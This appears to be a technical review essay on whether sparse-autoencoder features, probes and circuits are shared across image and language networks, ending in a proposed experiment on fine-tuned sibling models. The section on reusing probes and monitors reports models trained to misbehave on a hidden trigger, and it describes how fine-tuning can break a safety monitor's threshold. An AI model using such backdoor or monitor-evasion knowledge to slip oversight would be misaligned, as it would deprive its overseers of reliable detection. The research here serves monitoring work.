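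Thasarathan and colleagues matched the features in their jointly trained dictionary one to one with those in the separately trained dictionaries. Only 23% for SigLIP, 26% for DinoV2 and 38% for the ViT had a match with a cosine above 0.5, a looser threshold than the usual 0.7. The 1,000 features that co-fired most matched more closely, with average cosines of 0.40, 0.65 and 0.52 respectively, so frequently shared features are easier to find without joint training. But the baseline was random vectors rather than a second dictionary trained on the same network, so retraining alone could account for many of the failed matches.

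### Important concepts that another network lacks

A method that extracts features from each network separately can find important features that aren't shared. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, did this for four pairs of image networks. For each class of image, they factorised a network's activations A into ten concepts, so that A ≈ UW, where U holds the strength of each concept on each image patch and W holds the concept directions. They then tried to predict one network's concept strengths from the other network's activations, choosing weights V to minimise

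(1/n) Σ (A₁V − U₂)² + λ‖V‖₁

The second term favours predictions that use few neurons. A concept's similarity score is the correlation between its predicted and actual strengths on new images. The two networks don't need a common coordinate system, because the regression learns a mapping between them.

Kondapaneni and colleagues measured importance with integrated gradients, which average the gradient of the network's prediction as the concepts' strengths rise from zero to their actual values. This avoids the problem that ordinary gradient attribution has with confident networks.

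Most concepts had similarity scores above 0.6, but in three of the four pairs, several concepts of medium or high importance had low or medium similarity. The exception was DINO and MAE, two networks pretrained differently and then fine-tuned on the same bird photographs. One important concept in a ResNet-50 responded to hands lifting barbells. The best prediction of this concept from a small vision transformer was too high for weight plates and too low for people, which suggests that the transformer had no separate feature for the action.

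The ResNets also had a long tail of concepts that were both unimportant and dissimilar, but some of this apparent link between importance and sharing must come from the regression. When Kondapaneni and colleagues used the regression to predict a single network's concepts from its own activations, important concepts in the ResNets were still easier to predict than unimportant ones.

Kondapaneni and colleagues next replaced each concept's strengths with the other network's predictions and measured how far the output changed. Poor predictions changed the output only when the concept was important. They conclude that most of the difference between models comes from moderately similar and moderately important concepts. As a rough guide, suppose each concept contributes its importance multiplied by one minus its similarity. A concept with importance 0.9 and similarity 0.95 then contributes 0.045,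 one with 0.1 for both contributes 0.09, and one with 0.5 for both contributes 0.25.

Their most controlled example resembles the earlier case of one base and two objectives. They trained two ResNet-18 networks from scratch on bird photographs, some with a small pink square added. The square appeared on 70% of the first network's pictures of one duck species, so it helped identify that species. It appeared on half of the second network's pictures of every species, so it didn't help. The second network's activations couldn't predict the first network's pink-square concept (the similarity was about zero), although they predicted two other concepts for the same species well.

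The study does not report a correlation between importance and similarity, so it doesn't show how often importance predicts sharing. A high similarity score also requires only that some combination of the other network's neurons carries the same information, which is a weaker requirement than a single matching feature. With 20 concepts per class instead of 10, the number of dissimilar concepts rose disproportionately.

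### What 162 image networks share

With only two or three networks, it's hard to tell whether a shared feature is universal or just common to that group. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared 162 networks and found almost no relationship between universality and importance.

They showed each network the same 22,248 pictures of objects and recorded how similar its activations were for every pair. They then approximated each table of similarities S with 50 dimensions, S ≈ WWᵀ, where each column of W contains every picture's non-negative score on one dimension. A dimension might have high scores for animals, for example, or for anything red. Because the dimensions are lists of scores for the same pictures, they can be compared directly across networks, even though the networks' activations can't.

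For dimension k of network m, universality is its average squared cosine with its one-to-one match in each of the other 161 networks:

U(m, k) = (1/161) Σ cos²(wₘₖ, its match)

Mahner and colleagues corrected the scores for the agreement expected if the pictures were shuffled. The corrected scores ranged from almost zero to 0.54. Repeated runs on a single network typically agreed at 0.84, so even the most universal dimensions fell well short of that level.

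A dimension's importance was the drop in explained variance from removing it from the approximation of S. The rank correlation between importance and universality was 0.01 across all 8,100 dimensions, and the median within individual networks was 0.08.

Universal dimensions differed from the others mainly in their content. Volunteers recruited online looked at the 64 highest-scoring pictures for each of 1,059 dimensions and judged whether the pictures shared a concept or an appearance. They found no pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions but in only 4% of the most universal. In the most universal group, 80% of dimensions reflected a shared concept, sometimes with a shared appearance. Universality also correlated with how well the object's category explained a dimension's scores (rank correlation 0.63). A dimension can be conceptual without being general in the sense used here, since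 a dimension for food applies to few pictures.

The difference from Thasarathan and colleagues' result probably comes partly from the measure of universality. A cosine ignores the overall size of a dimension's scores, and the correction for chance removes the advantage of dimensions that are active on many pictures, whereas counting co-fires does neither. However, Mahner and colleagues kept only 50 dimensions per network, which may leave out most of the unimportant ones, so a correlation across thousands of features could exist without showing up among the top 50. Both studies measured importance by reconstruction, not by effect on the network's output.

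Architecture, network size and accuracy did not explain which networks had the most universal dimensions. The training task mattered in at least one group, whose networks shared an architecture and training images but were each trained on a different visual task. Their average scores were low, from 0.05 to 0.12 against a median of 0.22 for all 162 networks, and those trained to recognise objects or scenes scored highest. Mahner and colleagues also examined nine networks that other researchers had trained further to match human judgments of similarity, and eight had become more universal.

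### Language models with different coordinates

Language models present a more basic problem. Their layers communicate through the residual stream, a vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Suppose a layer reads this vector h through a weight matrix W. If every activation is rotated by an orthogonal matrix R, and the layer's weights are rotated to compensate, the result is the same:

(WRᵀ)(Rh) = Wh

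A network therefore works equally well in any rotated coordinate system, apart from some complications with normalisation, so two networks could have identical features that point in unrelated directions.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, argues that this is close to what happens. McCann, an independent researcher, tested two kinds of small model. One was a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 parameters that checks whether brackets match, and the other was Pythia 70M, for which nine training runs from different seeds are public. He trained a dictionary on one network and applied it to another. He then aligned the networks by running both on the same text and finding the rotation that brought their activations closest together:

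R = argmin ‖A₂O − A₁‖, over all orthogonal matrices O

This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution and needs only one batch of activations. The dictionary itself stayed the same.

| | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained, Pythia 70M | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Average correlation of feature activity, bracket model | 0.03 to 0.51 | 0.27 to 0.74 |
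| Average correlation of feature activity, Pythia 70M | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
| Features with a correlation above 0.5, Pythia 70M | 0 to 8% | 15 to 51% |

The rotations looked random. In Pythia, which has 512 dimensions, McCann measured an average distance from the identity of 31.99, close to the 32.00 expected of a random rotation. The expected value comes from ‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R), which holds for any orthogonal matrix R in d dimensions. The trace of a random rotation is close to zero, so the distance should be about √(2d).

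Alignment clearly restores reconstruction, but good reconstruction is weak evidence that the networks share individual features. In the bracket model, the dictionary explained about 98–99% of the variance in another network's aligned activations, barely more than the 94–98% it explained in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. Correlations of feature activity are a stricter test, and they suggest that a single rotation recovers only some of the features. McCann attributes the missing features to differences that a rotation can't capture.

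Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with random rotation. Before any alignment, at least 99% of the features in Pythia's middle layers had a match in another seed's dictionary with a cosine above 0.5, and the average cosine was 0.91 to 0.93. If the coordinates differed by a random rotation, the best cosine would usually be below 0.2. McCann's explanation is that the decoders match while the encoders read from rotated coordinates, but the decoders also have to rebuild the rotated activations. Perhaps the dictionaries started from the same random directions and many features stayed near them, as may have happened in the pruning study.

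McCann also tested whether importance carries over between networks, but for components rather than features. He measured the effect of removing each of the bracket model's ten components (eight attention heads and two feed-forward layers) and used those effects to predict the effects in networks trained from four other seeds. The correlations were 0.52 to 0.69. This is only suggestive, because with ten components, a correlation of 0.6 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.89.

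Rotation may not be enough for models of different sizes. McCann reports a 2025 finding by Chen and colleagues that affine maps, which can also stretch and shift the activations, transfer features between such models. A small model's dictionary could then serve as the starting point for a larger model's, saving computation. McCann's own method hasn't been tested on anything larger than Pythia 70M.

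### Why siblings are an easier case

Models fine-tuned from the same base model inherit its coordinate system, so researchers can compare them without aligning them first. This is why dictionaries trained on base models worked on most chat models.

Enough training can still change the coordinates. Between steps 3,000 and 143,000 of a single Pythia 70M run, the best rotation at one layer was a distance of 16.81 from the identity. By the formula above, its trace is about 371, so directions keep an average cosine of 371/512, or about 0.72, with their original positions. This rotation alone would put many features just below the usual threshold of 0.7. Most fine-tuning is much shorter. When Kondapaneni and colleagues fine-tuned DINO on bird photographs twice with different seeds, the concepts of the two versions had an average similarity of 0.89, compared with 0.80 between DINO and MAE.

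The shared coordinates also mean that a correlation between importance and sharing in independent networks may not hold for siblings. Comparing independent networks requires translating between their coordinates, and the methods for doing this favour strong features. In McCann's alignment, an error in a direction with a variance of 100 counts a hundred times as much as the same error in a direction with a variance of 1. The rotation therefore fits strong directions best, and features that contribute little to the activations may fail to match even when both networks have them. Training a joint dictionary has a similar bias, because it also minimises reconstruction error. A comparison of siblings can skip this step, so any part of the correlation that came from it would disappear.

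An independent network has a feature only if its own training produced it, so usefulness plausibly affects which features two such networks share. Siblings, by contrast, can both inherit a feature that neither uses, so importance explains less about which inherited features they share. Features that fine-tuning adds are closer to the independent case because each sibling has to learn them separately. Yu and colleagues' results with two students suggest that similar training can at least push siblings in similar directions.

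## What a negative result would imply about universality

Suppose someone runs the missing experiment on two siblings and finds that a feature's importance in A doesn't predict whether it reappears in B. It would be tempting to conclude that features aren't universal, but that conclusion depends on four further claims:

1. If A and B had the same features, A's important features would reappear more often than its other features.
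2. The measurements are accurate enough to reveal a link between importance and reappearance if one exists.
3. A feature with no match in B's dictionary doesn't exist in B.
4. What holds for A and B holds for neural networks in general.

The first claim is false, and the other three need evidence of their own.

### A null result fits almost any sharing rate

If A and B had exactly the same features, every feature would reappear, and there would be nothing for importance to predict. There is almost nothing to predict if 98% of features are shared. Suppose 980 of A's 1,000 features reappear in B, including all of the top 50. The top 50 then reappear at only 1.02 times the average rate, and the correlation between being in the top 50 and reappearing is 0.03. Even if the 20 missing features were the 20 least important, the rank correlation between importance and reappearing would be only 0.24.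 AUROC would be 1 in that case, but with only 20 missing features, a useless ranking could easily score anywhere from 0.37 to 0.63 by chance.

Now suppose only 20 of the 1,000 features reappear, scattered evenly through the ranking. Importance again doesn't predict which features reappear, but now A and B have almost no features in common.

The reappearance rate and its predictability are therefore separate findings, which can combine in four ways:

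| | Importance predicts reappearance | Importance doesn't predict reappearance |
|---|---|---|
| Most features reappear | 90% overall, 100% of the top 50. The models share nearly everything, and the exceptions are less important features. | 98% overall, 98% of the top 50. The models share nearly everything, and the exceptions could be anywhere in the ranking. |
| Few features reappear | 20% overall, 60% of the top 50. The models share many of their important features but differ in most others. | 2% overall, 2% of the top 50. The models share almost nothing, and the ranking doesn't help to find what they do share. |

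Universality mainly concerns the row, while the null result only identifies the column.

Real networks show the same separation. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, removing the dominant direction from GPT-2's activations made the top 50 features far more likely to recur across dictionaries trained from different seeds, but hardly changed the rate for the whole dictionary. The two students that Yu and colleagues compared belong in the top row, since neither gained or lost any frequently used features. The 162 image networks that Mahner and colleagues compared are closer to the bottom right, because their universality scores were modest and almost unrelated to importance.

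A null result for importance also doesn't mean that reappearance is random, since something else may predict it, as neighbor crowding did for Lim and colleagues. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise unstable features from their decoder directions alone, and it worked almost as well on a dictionary from another seed as on the one it was trained on.

### How noise can hide a real link

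Measurement error weakens correlations. If the errors in two measures are random and unrelated, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of importance × reliability of matching)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that comes from real differences between features instead of error. A researcher can estimate it by taking the same measurement twice, independently, and correlating the results. Suppose the true correlation is 0.5, importance has a reliability of 0.8, and matching has a reliability of 0.5. The observed correlation is then

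0.5 × √(0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.32

A reliability of 0.5 is realistic for matching against a single dictionary. The reliability of one yes-or-no result is the variance of pᵢ across features divided by p̄(1 − p̄), where pᵢ is the probability that feature i has a match in a new dictionary and p̄ is the average of those probabilities. In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries, most features recurred either nearly always or almost never. If the remaining features are spread evenly between those extremes, the reliability is about 0.6.

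Averaging over more dictionaries would improve reliability. If one dictionary gives a reliability of r, the average over n dictionaries has a reliability of nr/(1 + (n − 1)r). Using four dictionaries would raise the reliability from 0.5 to 0.8 and the observed correlation in the example from 0.32 to 0.40.

Random noise shrinks a correlation but doesn't erase it, so a large enough sample can still detect it. With 50 features, a correlation of 0.32 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.04 to 0.55, and another sample could easily give a result near zero. With 10,000 independent features, chance would rarely produce a correlation beyond ±0.02. At the same reliabilities, an observed correlation of zero would then rule out a true correlation above about 0.03. A null result from a large dictionary can be strong evidence that no link exists, but only if the researcher has measured both reliabilities.

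The formula doesn't help if the errors are systematic. GPT-2's tiles, for example, look very important but rarely recur, which can hide a positive link or make it look negative. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, GPT-2 stayed the same, but starting just one dictionary feature along the dominant direction cut the median number of tiles from 65 to 1 and raised the top 50's sharing rate from 5.5% to 68%. Reconstruction outside that direction became slightly worse.

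### A missing match is not a missing feature

B's dictionary may have missed a feature that B has. A researcher might rule this out because the dictionary reconstructs B's activations almost perfectly, but that can be misleading. If a share w of the variance lies along one dominant direction, and the dictionary rebuilds that direction well, then

reported error ≈ (1 − w) × error outside the dominant direction

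In Qwen 2.5 7B, the dictionaries explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. The unexplained share was about 890 times larger outside that direction than overall.

Even a complete dictionary may not be unique, so the models could share a subspace even if few individual features match. If B's dictionary misses features at random, the overall reappearance rate falls and any link with importance weakens. If it misses mostly weak features, important features may seem to reappear more often because they are easier to find. Retraining A's own dictionary gives a baseline for both effects.

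### The same feature can have a different use

A feature can also survive fine-tuning while the model's use of it changes. Laubrock (2026) studied this in *Represented but misread*, using six base models and their post-trained versions. The study compared the models' answers about a property with the predictions of linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read that property from a model's activations.

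One task was to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not, and often ranked the texts in the wrong order. Post-training made these answers worse on average, but it improved answers on another task, judging whether negated statements were true. The probes for that task had perfect or near-perfect accuracy in every model, while several base models answered poorly until post-training corrected them.

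To find out where the change happened, Laubrock swapped activations between versions of the same model. In the two models with saved checkpoints from each training stage, swapping activations at positions after the text, such as those of the question, transferred the change in authorship judgments. Swapping the text's own activations did not transfer it from the middle layers onward, though they contributed in earlier layers in one of the two models. For negated statements, the statement's activations contributed in all four models that Laubrock traced, strongly in one.

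A small amount of training data can determine how a model uses what it represents. Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to a fine-tuning set. The model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages but were inverted on chat messages, while the probes at the text positions changed little. If a feature carries the information the probes detect, its importance could rise or fall, or its effect could reverse, without the feature disappearing.

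Importance can also depend on the text used to measure it, even within one model. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, 2026) ablated the same features of Gemma 2 2B in many contexts and recorded how the scores for possible next tokens changed. Few features had the same kind of effect every time. Features tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, often had effects that varied along a few directions. Features used for copying or following a rule in the prompt usually had scattered effects, probably because the token being copied changes from prompt to prompt.

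If a researcher ranks model A's features on text with little repetition, a copying feature may rank low even if both fine-tuned models have it. A ranking based on other text might predict which features reappear.

### Different parts can do the same job

The strongest evidence for distinguishing a network's parts from what they do comes from *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), which extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for the same simple task. Each prompt contains a random sequence of words, then some unrelated words, then the start of the sequence again, and the model has to predict the word that came next the first time. The words came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to very common in the training data, or from a mixture of all four.

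The circuits consisted of connections between the models' components. An algorithm found them by removing each connection that had little effect on the output. In Pythia 1.4B, circuits from different bands had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.37, and two circuits from the same band had a similarity of only 0.39. Most of the variation came from repeating the extraction on new examples, so the low similarity between bands doesn't show that the model handles rare and common words differently.

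To test whether the differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the connections that appeared in only one band's circuits and added them to the core that appeared in every condition. They measured how much this improved accuracy on that band and on the others, then calculated

transfer efficiency = average gain on other bands / gain on the same band

This was between 81% and 97%, but would be close to zero if the connections were specialised. In Pythia 1.4B, accuracy rose by 0.756 on the same band and by 0.733 on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the core alone lacked.

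They also checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers on a task with two rules, one that required copying from the prompt and one that required using a memorised table. Direct ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules.

| Comparison | Overlap of connections | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency bands, Pythia 70M | 0.76 | 81% |
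| Word-frequency bands, Pythia 1.4B | 0.37 | 97% |
| Copying and memorised table, small transformers | 0.21 | −6% |

Between the two Pythia models, overlap fell by half while transfer improved, although Pythia 70M is a weak comparison because it often fails the task. Overlap was lowest where the computations differed, but overlap alone separated the last two rows less clearly than the transfer test did.

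Importance helped predict which connections recurred. By a separate importance measure, the connections found in every condition ranked well above the cut-off for inclusion in a circuit, while those found in only one condition mostly ranked below it. Some of this agreement is expected, because the extraction algorithm also selects connections by their effect on the output. Still, it suggests that low overlap can come mainly from parts near the cut-off.

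If features behave the same way, A and B could solve a problem with different features, and a count of matching features would miss what the two models have in common. This is only an analogy, because Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the inputs to one model instead of comparing two models, and they didn't examine features inside components. Li's results also give some reason for caution, because combinations of features from one dictionary rarely reproduced the effect of an unmatched feature from another.

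The opposite mistake is to assume that matching parts perform the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Franco and colleagues that one attention head can keep its general role but carry different signals when the wording of the prompt changes.

### Which versions of universality are at risk

A null result would contradict the claim that the features a network depends on most are the ones other networks share, at least for the models tested. How much it would weaken strong universality depends on how many features reappear. If 98% do, it wouldn't weaken it at all, but if 50% reappear at every level of importance, defenders of strong universality can no longer dismiss the unshared features as noise, because the models depend on them as much as on the shared ones.

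Weak universality is harder to refute with siblings such as A and B, because it allows features to depend on the training data, and one sibling was fine-tuned on code and the other on contracts. A better test would use siblings fine-tuned on the same data in a different random order. If they ended up with different important features, and retraining the dictionaries couldn't explain the difference, that would be evidence against weak universality.

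The null result fits well with Chughtai and colleagues' finding that small networks drew on the same family of features but differed arbitrarily in which ones they learned. It also doesn't contradict McCann's claim that dictionaries are universal up to rotation.

*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) used learned adapters to map several language models into a common space and trained one dictionary of 32,768 features on four of them, with 32 features active at a time. On matched inputs, any two of these four models shared about 24 of their 32 active features (a Jaccard similarity of 0.59 to 0.61). The overlap was similar for OLMo, a fifth model that was not used to train the dictionary. The adapters may create some of this agreement, so it is weaker evidence than finding the same features in each model separately.

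A high rate of shared features between two models fine-tuned from the same base may show only that both inherited the base model's features. A low rate would be more informative. If even these models have different features after ordinary fine-tuning, universality across independently trained networks looks less likely, provided that the dictionaries didn't cause the apparent difference.

### Carrying a probe, monitor or label to a new model

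A null result would mean that researchers can't assume a feature is in model B just because it was important in model A. How cautious they need to be depends on how many features reappear. If 98% do, a quick check may be enough, but if only 20% do, it's better to assume that a feature is missing until a test finds it.

Probes can be more robust than single features. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on a stronger model's outputs. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on a separate set of prompts.

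A probe computes w·x + b, where x is the activation and w and b are fixed, so changes in x at right angles to w don't affect its output. If rotation were the only change, the probes should have kept 82–86% of the separation between safe and unsafe prompts in the reasoning models, but they kept 88–98%. Accuracy also didn't fall more where the rotation was larger.

In the reasoning models, the safety direction rotated about as much as 38 comparison directions based on labels unrelated to safety. This resembles the top right case in the four-case table, where nearly everything persists and what a direction represents doesn't predict how well it persists. The comparison is loose because Tsatsos didn't measure how much the models relied on any of these directions.

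Moving a probe from one sibling to the other could be harder than moving it from the base model. If each sibling has rotated a direction by 35°, the two versions could be up to 70° apart, with a cosine of only 0.34, but they could also coincide if both rotated the same way. Some evidence from 2024 is encouraging. Tsatsos reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues deliberately trained models to misbehave when they saw a trigger, and found that directions for detecting this transferred well between models with the same base but different hidden goals, but did not transfer to models with a different base.

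Good AUROC doesn't guarantee that a monitor's alarm threshold will still work, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If fine-tuning shifts every activation by v, every score changes by w·v, which leaves the order intact but could push many harmless requests over the threshold. A monitor therefore needs a new threshold, set on examples from the new model. Faults in the original monitor can also carry over. In one test set, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29–42% of the harmless prompts designed to sound harmful.

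Other probes transfer less well. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) used probes to predict how well a model would perform at later points in training. One type of probe still had an AUROC of about 0.75 at the final checkpoint, while another's fell from 0.67 to 0.56. How well a probe transferred depended on its type as well as on how much the model had changed.

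Laubrock's results show that a probe can still detect what a model represents after fine-tuning, even if the model no longer acts on that information in the same way. An accurate probe may therefore become less useful for predicting behaviour.

Before reusing a feature's label in a new model, a researcher should confirm that the feature still fires on what the label describes, then ablate it to see whether it still has the expected effect. The label may also help identify which features to distrust. Among Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 features, 39% of the explanations for unstable features mentioned substrings, compared with 11% for stable ones. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy from the explanations alone. But stability here means recurrence across dictionary seeds, and no one has tested whether the explanations also predict recurrence in fine-tuned variants.

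### A decisive test

The test needs several sibling models that differ enough for some features to disappear. Six would be a reasonable start, with two fine-tuned on code, two on contracts and two on medical text, using a different seed within each pair. This gives 3 comparisons with the same data and 12 with different data, which would separate the effect of the data from chance. Some kinds of fine-tuning change the model too little to be useful. Tsatsos excluded several reinforcement-learning checkpoints because their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's.

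Each sibling then needs about ten dictionaries, all trained on the same text from separate random starting points. The researcher should remove the dominant direction before training them, so that tiles don't fill the top of the ranking. For each feature i in one of A's dictionaries, the effect of fine-tuning can be estimated as

Dᵢ = (share of A's other dictionaries with a match) − (share of B's dictionaries with a match)

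If a feature has a match in 90% of A's other dictionaries and 40% of B's, Dᵢ is 0.5, which suggests that the siblings really differ. If it has a match in 40% of each, Dᵢ is zero, and its absence from some of B's dictionaries gives no evidence about the effect of fine-tuning.

Importance should be measured as the increase in loss when a feature is ablated, on text not used to train or match the dictionaries. The researcher should use the same text for all the sibling models and score general writing and each fine-tuning subject separately, so that the test also measures how general each feature is. Ranking the features separately on each half of the text would show how reliable the ranking is.

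Similar decoder directions can identify candidate matches, but the final criterion should be functional. Because the siblings' later layers differ, the comparison should take place inside one model. The researcher can run both models on the same text, remove the feature's contribution from A, and insert the contribution of its match from B. The error is

E = Σ‖change in A's output after the swap‖² / Σ‖change in A's output after ablation‖²

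with both sums taken over many texts. A perfect substitute gives 0, and a substitute no better than deletion gives 1. Li's limit of 0.25 would be a reasonable threshold. Calculating the changes separately for each text before adding them up matters because, as Hoang and colleagues found, the same feature can affect different tokens in different contexts. The researcher can then ablate the match in B. If the swap works but the ablation has a different effect, the siblings share the feature but use it differently.

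Important features may reappear more often just because they are frequent or strong. To control for this, a researcher can match each of the top 200 features with five less important ones that have nearly the same firing rate and the same average strength when active. If 80% of the top features and 70% of the controls reappear, the 10-point difference has a standard error of about 3.2 points. With only 50 top features, the standard error would be about 6.4 points, too large to detect the difference reliably. Near-copies among the features would increase both standard errors.

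The matching procedure also needs to be tested on cases with known answers. Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a randomly initialised GPT-2 and found that few features were stable, even though many still received convincing explanations. A similar baseline would show how often the procedure finds features that training didn't create. As a positive control, the researcher could add a marker that predicts the right answer to one sibling's training data, then check that the procedure finds a new feature for the marker only in that sibling.

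The researcher should analyse each pair of siblings separately before averaging the results, because pooling can mislead. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the share of connections common to every condition had a correlation of 0.96 with circuit size across all their models, but an average correlation of 0.01 within individual models. Pooling siblings that have changed by different amounts could similarly make importance appear to predict reappearance even if it doesn't within each pair.

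The researcher should fix the prediction before looking at any matches. The prediction might be that the top 200 features will reappear at least 10 percentage points more often than their controls in the comparisons with different data. A negative result would then require a confidence interval that includes zero and excludes a 10-point advantage. Enough controls would also have to disappear for such an advantage to be possible. If 95% of the controls reappear, the top features' rate can be at most 5 points higher, and the test would need sibling models with more fine-tuning.
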